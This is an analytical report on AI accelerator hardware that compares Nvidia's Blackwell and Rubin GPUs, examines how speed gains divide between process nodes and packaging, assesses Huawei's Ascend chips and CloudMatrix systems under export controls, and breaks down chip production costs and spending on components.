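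Packaging may also explain part of the small gain in speed per square millimetre. Each Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors, 30% more than the H100 on about the same area. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen AI GPU revealed* points out that each die needs only four memory interfaces, because the two dies share eight memory stacks. Memory interfaces take up a lot of space for few transistors, so having fewer of them leaves more room for logic.

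The same 2.27-fold gain can also be attributed to architecture. Tirumala and Wong (2024) report in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* that each of Blackwell's processor blocks performs 4,096 16-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle, twice as many as Hopper's. This factor of 2, multiplied by 1.14 from slightly more blocks and a higher clock speed, accounts for the whole gain. So does a factor of 1.97 from silicon multiplied by 1.15 from everything else. Both breakdowns are correct because the larger blocks take up the area that the second die adds. Counting the larger blocks and the added silicon as separate gains would overstate the total by about a factor of two.

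### Blackwell Ultra and Rubin

Nvidia's next product, Blackwell Ultra, improved on Blackwell without a new node or a larger package. It has the same process, transistor count (208 billion) and number of dies (two), but Nvidia lists its dense 4-bit speed at 15 petaFLOP/s, up from 10. Its 8-bit floating-point speed stayed at 5 petaFLOP/s. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* suggests that Nvidia made room by removing circuits for higher precision, and the specifications of the eight-GPU boards fit this explanation. From the B200 board to the B300 board, 64-bit matrix speed fell from 296 teraFLOP/s to 10, and 8-bit integer speed fell by 96%. Maximum power also rose from 1,200 watts per GPU to 1,400. The 50% gain benefits anyone who runs 4-bit models, but Nvidia can make this kind of trade only while there are other circuits left to remove.

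NVIDIA changed the node, package, memory and matrix circuits at once with Rubin. The next table compares Rubin with the Blackwell GPU in the GB200, using specifications from NVIDIA and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. All speeds are for dense computation.

| | Blackwell | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billion) | 208 | 336 | 1.6 |
| 64-bit vector speed (teraFLOP/s) | 40 | 33 | 0.8 |
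| 32-bit vector speed (teraFLOP/s) | 80 | 130 | 1.6 |
| 16-bit matrix speed (teraFLOP/s) | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit matrix speed (teraFLOP/s) | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5 |
| 4-bit matrix speed (teraFLOP/s) | 10,000 | 35,000 | 3.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4 |

Rubin is between 0.8 and 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, depending on the format. Nvidia's comparison shows a fivefold improvement in 4-bit inference, from 10 to 50 petaFLOP/s, but its product page lists the 50 as a sparse figure.

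The 16-bit and 32-bit gains match the growth in transistors almost exactly. The 8-bit and 4-bit gains are more than twice as large, because Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix circuits for those formats only, as Ibarra and colleagues explain. Converting everything to bit-operations still leaves two different gains, because Blackwell performs about 40,000 trillion bit-operations per second in all three matrix formats, whereas Rubin performs 64,000 trillion at 16 bits and 140,000 trillion at 8 or 4.

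The extra transistors have at least two causes. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* that Nvidia moved to TSMC's N3P process. According to valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, Nvidia also changed the package by moving the circuits for links to other processors onto separate input-output dies, which leaves more room for logic on the two large dies.

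TSMC's density figures for N3E, a close relative of N3P, give a rough estimate of the node's contribution. If the node increased Rubin's density by a factor of 1.3, the figure for a typical chip, it accounts for 56% of the 16-bit gain and 21% of the 8-bit gain. If the factor was 1.6, the figure for pure logic, it accounts for all of the 16-bit gain and 38% of the 8-bit gain. The true contribution is probably in between, but a more exact answer may not exist, because the new node and moving input-output circuits to other dies increase each other's benefit. Logic shrinks on a new node while input-output circuits hardly do, so moving those circuits raises the density of the remaining die towards the figure for pure logic.

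### TSMC's 48-fold projection

The figures that most favour packaging are projections. TSMC projects that compute transistors per package will grow 48-fold between 2024 and 2029, and Tom's Hardware explains the calculation. The 2024 package has two compute dies made on N7, while the 2029 package has 24 made on A14, stacked on top of one another. That is 12 times as many dies, each with four times the density. On a logarithmic scale, packaging accounts for 64% of the growth and the newer node for 36%.

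N7 is an odd baseline because Nvidia's A100 used it in 2020, but by 2024 both the H100 and Blackwell used nodes from the N5 family. Density grows only about 2.3 times from N5 to A14. Tom's Hardware raises another doubt because the lower die in many stacked designs holds cache instead of compute. The table shows the effect of each correction.

| Assumptions | Growth in compute dies | Growth in density | Total | Packaging's share |
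|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's | 12 | 4 | 48 | 64% |
| N5 baseline | 12 | 2.3 | 28 | 75% |
| Half the stacked dies hold cache | 6 | 4 | 24 | 56% |
| Both | 6 | 2.3 | 14 | 68% |

Packaging's share is more than half in every row, but the total varies by a factor of more than three. With the N5 baseline, packaging's share rises only because the node contributes less. Packaging can therefore have a large share even when overall progress is slow.

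Existing products also suggest that a 48-fold increase by 2029 is too high an estimate. Two dies like the A100's have 108 billion transistors, and 48 times that is 5.2 trillion. This is 25 times the B200's 208 billion and 15 times Rubin's 336 billion. Nvidia took two years to go from the B200 to Rubin, so reaching 5.2 trillion by 2029 would require much faster growth than it has achieved so far.

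Of the factor of twelve, the larger interposers that SemiWiki describes contribute at least 4.2, and stacking dies in pairs contributes two. The remaining 1.4 has to come from giving compute a larger share of the package, which may not be possible. Twelve pairs of dies at the reticle limit would cover 10,300 square millimetres. On a 14-reticle interposer, that leaves about 70 square millimetres for each of the 24 memory stacks, but the base die of the CASCADE memory design described earlier measures 195. Either the interposer has to be considerably larger than 14 reticles or the compute dies have to be smaller than today's, in which case twelve times as many dies would not provide twelve times as much silicon.

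TSMC says the 2028 version holds about ten large compute dies, while Tom's Hardware counts 20 stacked dies. The figures agree if each position holds two stacked dies.

Packaging contributes to TSMC's 48-fold increase in compute transistors per package only by adding silicon. Transistors per unit of silicon therefore grow only by the density factor, which is 4 on TSMC's baseline and 2.3 on the realistic N5 baseline. If the package costs ten times as much, as Tom's Hardware expects, compute transistors per dollar would grow 4.8 times on TSMC's baseline and 2.8 times on the N5 baseline. The N5 figure would fall to 1.4 times if half of the stacked dies held cache.

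### Five generations in one number format

In Dally's breakdown, the node accounts for 13% of the improvement, but in the 16-bit comparison of Blackwell and Rubin it accounts for at least half. Following one number format over a longer period helps explain the difference, so the next table divides each GPU's dense 16-bit speed by its transistor count.

| GPU | Process | Processor silicon (mm²) | Transistors (billion) | 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Speed per billion transistors |
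|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 815 | 21 | 125 | 6.0 |
| A100 | N7 | 826 | 54 | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 4N | 814 | 80 | 990 | 12.4 |
| GB200's GPU | 4NP | about 1,600 | 208 | 2,500 | 12.0 |
| Rubin | N3P | two large dies plus input-output dies | 336 | 4,000 | 11.9 |

From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 32 times and transistor counts rose 16 times. Speed per transistor doubled at the H100 and has not risen since, so all later growth has come from adding transistors. Rubin's package holds two large dies instead of one, which accounts for about half of its transistors, so density must have grown about eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, density contributed 60% of the gain in speed, extra silicon 20% and better use of each transistor 20%. The share from extra silicon is slightly larger if Nvidia's transistor count for Rubin includes the input-output dies.

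This calculation excludes number formats by design, and it excludes the first matrix instructions because the V100 already had them. Those are the two largest items in Dally's list, so the node's share is much higher here. Both calculations are sound, but they suit different purposes. A user who has moved from 32-bit to 4-bit models has benefited from everything Dally counts. For forecasting the 2030s, the fixed-format result deserves more weight, because formats can shrink only a little further. After that, progress will depend on the number of transistors and how well designers use them.

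The second premise, that gains from sources other than the node have continued, is therefore only partly true. Since the H100, those gains have come from narrower number formats, wider low-precision circuits, faster memory and a second die. Of these, only the second die has greatly increased peak speed at constant precision, and it did so by adding silicon.

### Why attribution is ambiguous

Even with perfect data, there would be no single correct way to divide the credit, because the causes depend on one another. Suppose a new node doubles the number of transistors and a new format doubles what each transistor can do. Either change alone would add 100% to the original speed, but together they add 300%, and the last 100% comes only from the combination. Using logarithms splits that 100% evenly, but this is a convention and does not show what would have happened without the node.

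Dally's factor of 3 for the process illustrates the problem. Transistor density rose fivefold, from 26 million per square millimetre on the V100 to about 130 million on Blackwell, and Dally's period also includes the earlier move from 28 to 12 nanometres. Most of the added transistors must therefore contribute to gains he lists under other headings, especially through the matrix units he counts under instructions and formats. Those units need space, and at the V100's density, Blackwell's 208 billion transistors would cover about 8,000 square millimetres, more than nine reticles. Nvidia could not have sold such a product in 2024, so in this sense smaller transistors were necessary for much of the gain that Dally credits to design.

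Designers also decide which performance figures improve. Rubin has 62% more transistors than Blackwell but is slower at 64-bit vector arithmetic, because Nvidia chose to use the transistors for other things. N3P would therefore appear to have contributed nothing in a study based on 64-bit speed.

The choice of measure also explains why the model Epoch AI published in 2022 credited transistor size and core count with nearly all progress, almost the opposite of Dally's conclusion. The model measured 32-bit speed without the matrix units, so it could not capture gains from low-precision formats or matrix instructions. By that measure, speed rose only 20-fold, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X to 80 trillion on Blackwell, while Dally finds a 5,000-fold gain over the same period.

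The model also could not cleanly separate the effects of its two causes. The number of cores alone explained 94% of the variation in speed, and transistor size alone explained 51%, but smaller transistors allow designers to add cores. Epoch AI noted that its variables were strongly correlated and that it had not accounted for three-dimensional chip designs. It predicted a ceiling of between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second, and Rubin is already within that range at 130 trillion. Rubin's 4-bit speed is 270 times its 32-bit speed, so a ceiling on 32-bit speed does little to limit AI work.

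Nvidia temporarily used "GPU" to mean a single die instead of a package, which can also distort comparisons. The Rubin rack that TechSpot's *Nvidia showcases Vera Rubin AI superchip* calls NVL144 has the same 4-bit inference speed as today's Rubin NVL72, 3.6 exaFLOP/s, so each "GPU" has either 25 or 50 petaFLOP/s. Comparing Blackwell packages with Rubin dies would cut the gain in dense 4-bit speed from 3.5 times to 1.75 times. Counting only compute dies overstates the gain, because other dies in Rubin's package now do some of the large dies' former work, which leaves the large dies more room for arithmetic. Speed per compute die therefore rises faster than speed per unit of silicon.

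These breakdowns all explain peak speed, which can be quite different from the performance users get. Ibarra and colleagues compared the cloud company CoreWeave's tests of the DeepSeek-R1 model on an early Rubin rack with their own July 2026 measurements of GB300 racks. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second for each user, about four times as many at 200, and 5.4 times as many at 300, where the GB300 could barely run the model. At 150 tokens per second, Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 with software from 2025.

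Rubin has 2.3 times the dense 4-bit speed of the GB300's GPUs and 2.4 times their memory bandwidth, which would imply a gain of about two times from the hardware. The larger gains depend on how many users can share a batch at the required speed, and the tenfold gain also depends on a year of software work. None of these gains can be divided into fixed shares for the node and the package, because the total gain and the contribution of every part change with the required speed.

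## Whether packaging can replace a newer node

Nobody can divide past gains cleanly between nodes and other sources. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, offers a more direct test of whether packaging can replace a newer node, because it lacks access to newer nodes. US export controls bar it from TSMC's leading processes and keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so it has to rely on more dies, more links and better software.

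### Two dies in one package

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, joins two identical dies in one package with eight memory stacks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the vast majority of these dies were made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, from about $500 million of wafers that Huawei had bought through another company. The Ascend 950 of 2026 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Its two versions use the same compute dies. The 950PR is designed for reading prompts, and the 950DT has faster memory for generating text.

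| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | GB200's GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | mostly TSMC 7 nm | SMIC N+3 (7 nm class) | SMIC N+3 (7 nm class) | TSMC 4NP |
| Compute silicon (mm²) | about 1,330 | about 800 | about 800 | about 1,600 |
| 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 1.5 (integers) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 4-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | not supported | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 192 |
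| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| Links, one direction (TB/s) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Power, including share of system (kW) | 1.5 | not stated | about 1.8 | 2.0 |

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the 910C. Most of the other Huawei figures come from Epoch AI's analysis of the company's roadmap. The power figure for the 950DT is inferred from Epoch AI's projection for a Huawei data centre.

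Huawei's 910C performs about 0.75 petaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 76% of the H100's speed. One of its two dies alone would reach 38%, so combining them in one package closes much of the gap. But the 910C uses 1,330 square millimetres of silicon and Nvidia's H100 uses 814, so the 910C delivers less than half as much performance per square millimetre.

The 950 is slower than the 910C at 8-bit precision because Huawei cut the silicon in each package by 40%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to improve yield, since large dies are especially expensive on SMIC's less mature process. The 950 has about as much compute silicon as the H100 but half its 8-bit speed. Adding dies is a good way to make up for an older node only if a company can get enough working dies.

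### 384 packages against 72

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the 910C packages into one scale-up domain. Twelve racks hold the processors, four hold switches, and optical links connect the racks. The network lets all the processors communicate at full speed at once, as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does for the 72 packages in its single rack. The next table compares the two systems, mainly using Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

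| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| 16-bit speed per package (petaFLOP/s) | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Link bandwidth, one direction (TB/s) | 134 | 65 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Watts per teraFLOP/s | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 |

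Huawei more than made up for its slower processors in total speed, memory and link bandwidth, but it used about 4.4 times as much compute silicon to get 1.7 times the speed, and 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Patel and colleagues put the energy figure slightly higher, at 2.5 times.

The older node explains less than half of this penalty. At the same speed, logic on TSMC's N7 needs 1.43 times as much power as on N5. The H100, built on an N5-family node, draws about 1.43 watts per teraFLOP/s in an eight-GPU server. CloudMatrix draws only 1.3 times as much per teraFLOP/s, even though its figure includes a far larger network. The rest of the gap is between the H100 and Blackwell. These use nearly the same node, so the difference reflects Nvidia's design and its choice to run two dies more slowly. Optical modules probably explain little of the penalty, since CloudMatrix's 6,912 modules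 would draw an eighth of its power at an assumed 10 watts each.

Tests by Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, suggest that software can use much of the system's peak speed. The best evidence is how fast the chips read prompts, because that work depends on compute. Running the DeepSeek-R1 model, each 910C read 5,655 tokens per second, compared with 6,288 for the H100, although the 910C has only 76% of the H100's peak speed. Each 910C also generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with a published 2,172 for the H100. Generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, where the 910C has 96% of the H100's, so this result is weaker evidence of the higher efficiency that Zuo and colleagues claim.

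Communication between processors was also fast. Collecting results from experts spread over 256 processors took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. But the H800 servers were connected by an ordinary network, so this comparison does not show how CloudMatrix would do against an NVL72.

Huawei's next system is due to connect 8,192 of the 950s, but at that size it cannot give every pair of processors a full-speed connection. Traffic between distant processors has to share links, so performance will depend on how well software keeps communication between nearby processors.

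### The Horinger data centre

It is hard to observe from outside China how much computing these methods have produced. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated it for one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, which indicate how much heat the servers inside can give off. They found room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment in four buildings suited to AI. Moving fans and water vapour suggested that three were operating.

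Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the equipment in use at 170 megawatts, after allowing for racks that are still empty. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix of processors from Huawei's sales four months before each building opened. They estimated that there are about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with a combined speed equal to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

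Poor energy efficiency accounts for only part of that 14-fold gap. GB200 racks drawing 170 megawatts would equal about 211,000 H100s, 2.6 times Horinger's estimated capacity. If Colossus 2 is about as efficient as those racks, it must have more than five times as much power for its processors as Horinger, so Horinger is behind mainly because it is smaller.

Epoch AI expects another building to open there in 2028 with about 76,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT accelerators. It projects that the building would add the equivalent of 37,000 H100s and require 135 megawatts. That is 274 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with 476 at the site today. The 950DT would therefore be less energy-efficient than its predecessor at 8 bits, although 4-bit models would narrow or reverse the difference.

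### DeepSeek on the Ascend 950

On 1 December 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend processors. DeepSeek said Ascend 950 systems were already handling substantial production traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

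The wait is short largely because of caching. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of prompt tokens were already in the cache, which left about 2,800 per prompt to process. At the reported 26,030 tokens per second per 950DT, one accelerator would process those in about a tenth of a second, compared with almost four seconds for a full prompt with nothing cached.

According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, DeepSeek described its latency and economics as among the best in the world and put revenue at about 118 yuan per accelerator per hour. The published figures are good evidence that Huawei's hardware can serve a commercial model quickly. They don't show that it does so cheaply, because revenue depends on DeepSeek's prices and the figures include neither energy use nor a comparison with Nvidia on the same traffic.

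The December figures also provide no evidence about training. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's, whereas Shan and Patel (2026) call it mature in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. The December figures support Shan and Patel's view only for inference.

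### The older node, chip output and memory

Packaging helps Huawei with only one of its three obstacles, the older node. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030. Huawei nonetheless planned to quadruple performance per package between its 950 chip and the 970, due in 2028, with only about a 20% increase in density. Larger dies, more dies per package and better design would have to supply the remaining factor of 3.3. Epoch AI calls this "largely a packaging roadmap". *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei has since presented a faster schedule.

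Putting more dies in each package uses more silicon per accelerator, so a limited output of chips makes fewer accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's are 6.6 times as fast on average, so together they will provide 26 times as much computing power. Demand in China already exceeds supply, and Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

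The two versions of the 950 have the same compute dies but different memory, so comparing them shows the effect of limited HBM separately from that of the node. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper kind of memory because Huawei cannot get enough HBM. It would take 44 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model, while the 950DT would take 17.5, and a newer node for the compute dies would not change either figure.

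Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia would produce almost 200 times as much computing power, because it would have 73 times as much usable HBM and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 the gap would be about 100 times, with Nvidia having 11 times as much HBM and getting nine times as much computing power per gigabyte. Memory is therefore the larger cause of the gap in 2026, but Huawei's weaker processors would matter almost as much by 2028.

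### Stacking logic to imitate a newer node

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two or more layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. This density is the number of transistors in all layers divided by the area of one layer, so stacking raises it without reducing the amount of silicon per transistor.

However, stacking might recover some energy efficiency because signals can cross between layers instead of travelling along a die. Huawei reports 54% higher density and 41% lower power for its first folded phone processor. If AI accelerators achieved the same power reduction, it would be larger than TSMC's gain from a full node.

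Large accelerators are much harder to stack than phone chips. Epoch AI assumes that a 137-square-millimetre phone die yields 70%, in which case an 800-square-millimetre die with the same defect density would yield 12%. If dies were not tested before assembly, about half of the two-layer phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of the large ones. Testing single dies first and including spare cores would improve these yields considerably, but cooling two layers of hot logic would remain difficult. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030.

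### The case for specialised 12-nanometre chips

Better design is another possible substitute. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that specialised chips on a 12-nanometre process can beat general-purpose ones on 7 and 5 nanometres at deep learning. It begins by estimating how much a new node speeds up such work:

speedup = 1 ÷ (b/s_b + c/s_c + l/s_l)

Here b, c and l are the shares of running time limited by memory bandwidth, computing speed and latency (waiting on steps that cannot run in parallel). Each s is the factor by which the node speeds up that share. For language models, the article sets the shares at 26%, 64% and 10%. It estimates that moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes computing 14.5 times as fast and leaves bandwidth unchanged. If latency-limited work becomes 2.6 times as fast, the whole workload runs only 2.9 times as fast.

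This result depends largely on the assumption about bandwidth. Even infinitely fast logic could not give a speedup above 3.8 while 26% of the original running time stayed the same. If memory bandwidth doubled as well, the speedup would be 4.7. Bandwidth can rise without a new node for the processor, but newer logic processes also help, as in the base die of an HBM4 stack.

The article then simulates a specialised 12-nanometre design called Galileo. It has simpler cores than a GPU and sends data directly to the cores that need it, so it spends less time and energy moving data. A 498-square-millimetre version with the A100's peak speed was 2.5 times as fast as the A100 at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training. Moving the GPU forward one node, from the A100 to the H100, removed most of this advantage. A Galileo version near the reticle limit was only 1.4 times as fast as the H100 at inference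 and 1.1 times as fast at training, and it was slower at training the language model BERT.

A rival can also use the same specialised design on a newer node. In the article's model, a 5-nanometre chip is 2.6 times as fast as a 12-nanometre one at language-model work, so a 12-nanometre Galileo would run at about 38% of the speed of a 5-nanometre version. Galileo's lead over the H100 comes from comparing a specialised design with a more general one. Nvidia has since specialised too, for example by removing high-precision circuits from Blackwell Ultra to speed up 4-bit arithmetic, and Google designed its TPUs for AI from the start.

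Galileo also exists only in simulation, as a single chip without proven software. The 910C is a real specialised processor made on an older node. It performs about 1.5 times as many 16-bit operations per square millimetre as the A100, which TSMC makes on the same generation of process, but less than half as many as the H100. Specialisation can therefore make up for part of the disadvantage of an older node, but a competitor with a newer node can also specialise.

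### When substitution works

Packaging and links can replace a newer node most easily where electricity is cheap and plentiful. Matching a GB200 rack with CloudMatrix hardware takes about 190 kilowatts more power. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs around $100,000 a year, or 3% to 4% of the price of 72 accelerators at $40,000 each. This is affordable, but an operator whose site has a fixed power limit would get less than half as much computing from CloudMatrix as from GB200 racks. Patel and colleagues argue that power is not a limiting factor in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, also see building this capacity as a way for China to narrow the gap.

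Buyers must also be willing to accept larger systems and adapt their software. Chinese companies cannot legally buy an NVL72, so without CloudMatrix they would often have less computing power. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, and to pay more for computing when they cannot. Buyers who can choose freely have less reason to pay more, except for work limited by memory bandwidth. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

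Finally, the manufacturer needs spare production capacity. CloudMatrix uses about 2.7 times as much compute silicon as the GB200 rack to reach the same 16-bit speed, and it also needs more memory, assembly and optical links. Huawei has the electricity and the buyers but lacks this capacity, so its large systems have not given China a comparable share of the world's AI computing. Nvidia is better placed to use an older process in this way, and already does so with its Samsung-made Groq 3 processors.

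## What an AI chip costs and what limits its supply

Huawei's extra dies and links increased speed without making computation cheaper. The same could be true of the leading accelerators. Whether packaging lowers the cost of computation depends on what the parts cost and how much of any saving sellers pass on to buyers.

### What goes into a B200

Nvidia does not publish its costs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the most detailed public estimate for one of its accelerators. In the table below, the figure for auxiliary parts, such as the circuit board and power components, is what remains after subtracting the other costs. The two columns on the right repeat the calculation with a higher packaging yield.

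| Component | Epoch AI's estimate | Share | At 98% packaging yield | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% | $2,900 | 53% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% | $1,100 | 20% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% | $80 | 1% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% | $900 | 16% |
| Auxiliary parts | $500 | 8% | $500 | 9% |
| Total | $6,400 | | $5,480 | |

These are the prices Nvidia pays, so they include its suppliers' profits. If TSMC earned its recent average gross margin of 66% on the two logic dies, they would cost TSMC about $300 to make.

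Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that between 40% and 70% of the dies on it work, most likely 60%. About 60 dies of this size fit on a wafer. If 60% of them work, that leaves 36, and two working dies cost about $940, close to the estimate. For memory, Epoch AI multiplies 192 gigabytes by a price of $14 to $17 per gigabyte.

Packaging is harder to price. Epoch AI calculates the cost per Blackwell package by estimating how much of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue comes from Nvidia's CoWoS orders, then dividing by the number of packages. A second method gives nearly the same answer. In later work, Epoch AI prices a wafer of CoWoS-L, the version with silicon bridges, at $17,000. If the B200's interposer measures about 3.3 reticles, roughly 16 fit on a wafer, at about $1,060 each.

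The largest uncertainty is how many packages fail. A failed package takes its dies and memory with it, so at a packaging yield of y the loss per good accelerator is

loss = (cost of dies + cost of HBM) × (1/y − 1)

Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield between 65% and 95%. Each package contains $3,800 of dies and memory, so failed packages add $2,050 to the cost of each working one at a 65% yield and $200 at 95%. Epoch AI's central estimate of $1,000 corresponds to a yield of 79%.

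That was reasonable for early Blackwell production but is probably too pessimistic for 2026. According to Epoch AI's later work, a change to one mask had fixed Blackwell's early yield problem by late 2024, and yields kept improving through 2025. TSMC now reports yields over 98% for even larger packages, although it has not said what the figure covers. The loss is $80 at 98% yield and $420 at 90%. With mature packaging, a B200 therefore probably costs between $5,500 and $5,800 to make, if other prices have not changed.

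### What cheaper dies would save

Halving the cost of the B200's logic dies would save $450, or 7% of the chip's production cost. Counting the dies lost in failed packages raises the saving to 9%. Even if Nvidia passed on the whole $450, a buyer paying $30,000 to $40,000 would save only 1.1% to 1.5%. Halving the price of HBM would cut the production cost by 23%.

New nodes still matter because they also change what the dies can do. Suppose a new node doubled the cost of the dies and made them 30% faster, and everything else in the package stayed the same. The accelerator would cost 14% to 18% more to produce, so each operation would cost about a tenth less. But the gain disappears if the faster dies spend the time they save waiting for memory.

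### Production cost, purchase price and the data centre

The B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000, about five or six times its production cost, which gives a gross margin of roughly 80%. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin has been about 73%. Epoch AI suggests that the company-wide figure is lower because Nvidia sells most Blackwell GPUs inside servers and racks, whose other parts probably earn lower margins. Nvidia also has to pay for research, chip design and software out of its gross margin, so not all of it is profit.

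A data-centre operator also pays for servers, networking, cooling, buildings and electricity. A Blackwell GPU and its share of the rack draw about 2 kilowatts. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,050 a year, or $5,300 over five years, which is nearly as much as the accelerator costs to produce. Cutting this electricity use by a tenth would save the operator slightly more than halving the cost of the dies would.

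Ordinary memory and storage have also become a large expense. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory account for 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027. The 2027 figure looks too high. TrendForce expects total capital spending to rise by 50%, so memory spending would have to rise to 2.2 times its 2026 level. But Gartner (2026) expects worldwide memory revenue to grow by only 28% that year, from $837 billion to $1,076 billion. Both forecasts could be right only if the cloud companies' share of worldwide memory spending rose by about 70% in one year.

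### Did the two-die package make computation cheaper?

The third premise of the industry's argument is that gains from sources other than new nodes lower the cost of computation, rather than just making the product bigger. Comparing the H200 with the B200 can test this, because the two chips use nearly the same node. The H200 has one processor die and 141 gigabytes of HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that it costs $3,480 to produce.

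| | H200 | B200 | B200 at 98% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $3,480 | $6,400 | $5,480 |
| Cost per 16-bit teraFLOP/s | $3.52 | $2.84 | $2.44 |
| Cost per gigabyte of memory | $25 | $33 | $29 |
| Gigabytes per teraFLOP/s | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The B200 costs 19% less than the H200 per teraFLOP/s of 16-bit computing speed under Epoch AI's original yield assumption, and 31% less at 98% yield. Much of the saving comes from having less memory for each unit of computing speed. At $15 per gigabyte, HBM costs $2.14 per teraFLOP/s in the H200 and $1.28 in the B200. This 86-cent difference is larger than the whole 67-cent fall in cost under the original assumption, because the other costs rose from $1.38 to $1.56 per teraFLOP/s. At 98% yield, the other costs fall to $1.16, so the two-die package saves money on them only if few packages fail.

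The premise therefore holds for work limited by computing speed, such as training. It is weaker for text generation, which often depends on the accelerator's memory capacity, because memory's cost per gigabyte rose. The two production costs come from different versions of Epoch AI's model, so small differences between them mean little.

### Is value moving to packaging?

If packaging were taking over from transistors as the main source of value, its share of spending should be growing. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the components of their AI chips over two years:

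| Component | Share, first quarter of 2024 | Share, fourth quarter of 2025 | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% | 10% | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |

Spending on packaging doubled, but its share of the total fell because spending on memory grew faster. Memory accounted for almost two-thirds of the $30 billion increase. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, whereas a B300, which made up most of Nvidia's sales by the end of 2025, has 288.

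The fall in packaging's share is less certain than the rise in memory's, because packaging's ranges for the start and end of the period overlap and memory's don't. When only the cost of packaging varies within its likely range, its share is 14% to 24% at the start and 11% to 19% at the end. Memory's share is 48% to 56% at the start and 60% to 67% at the end.

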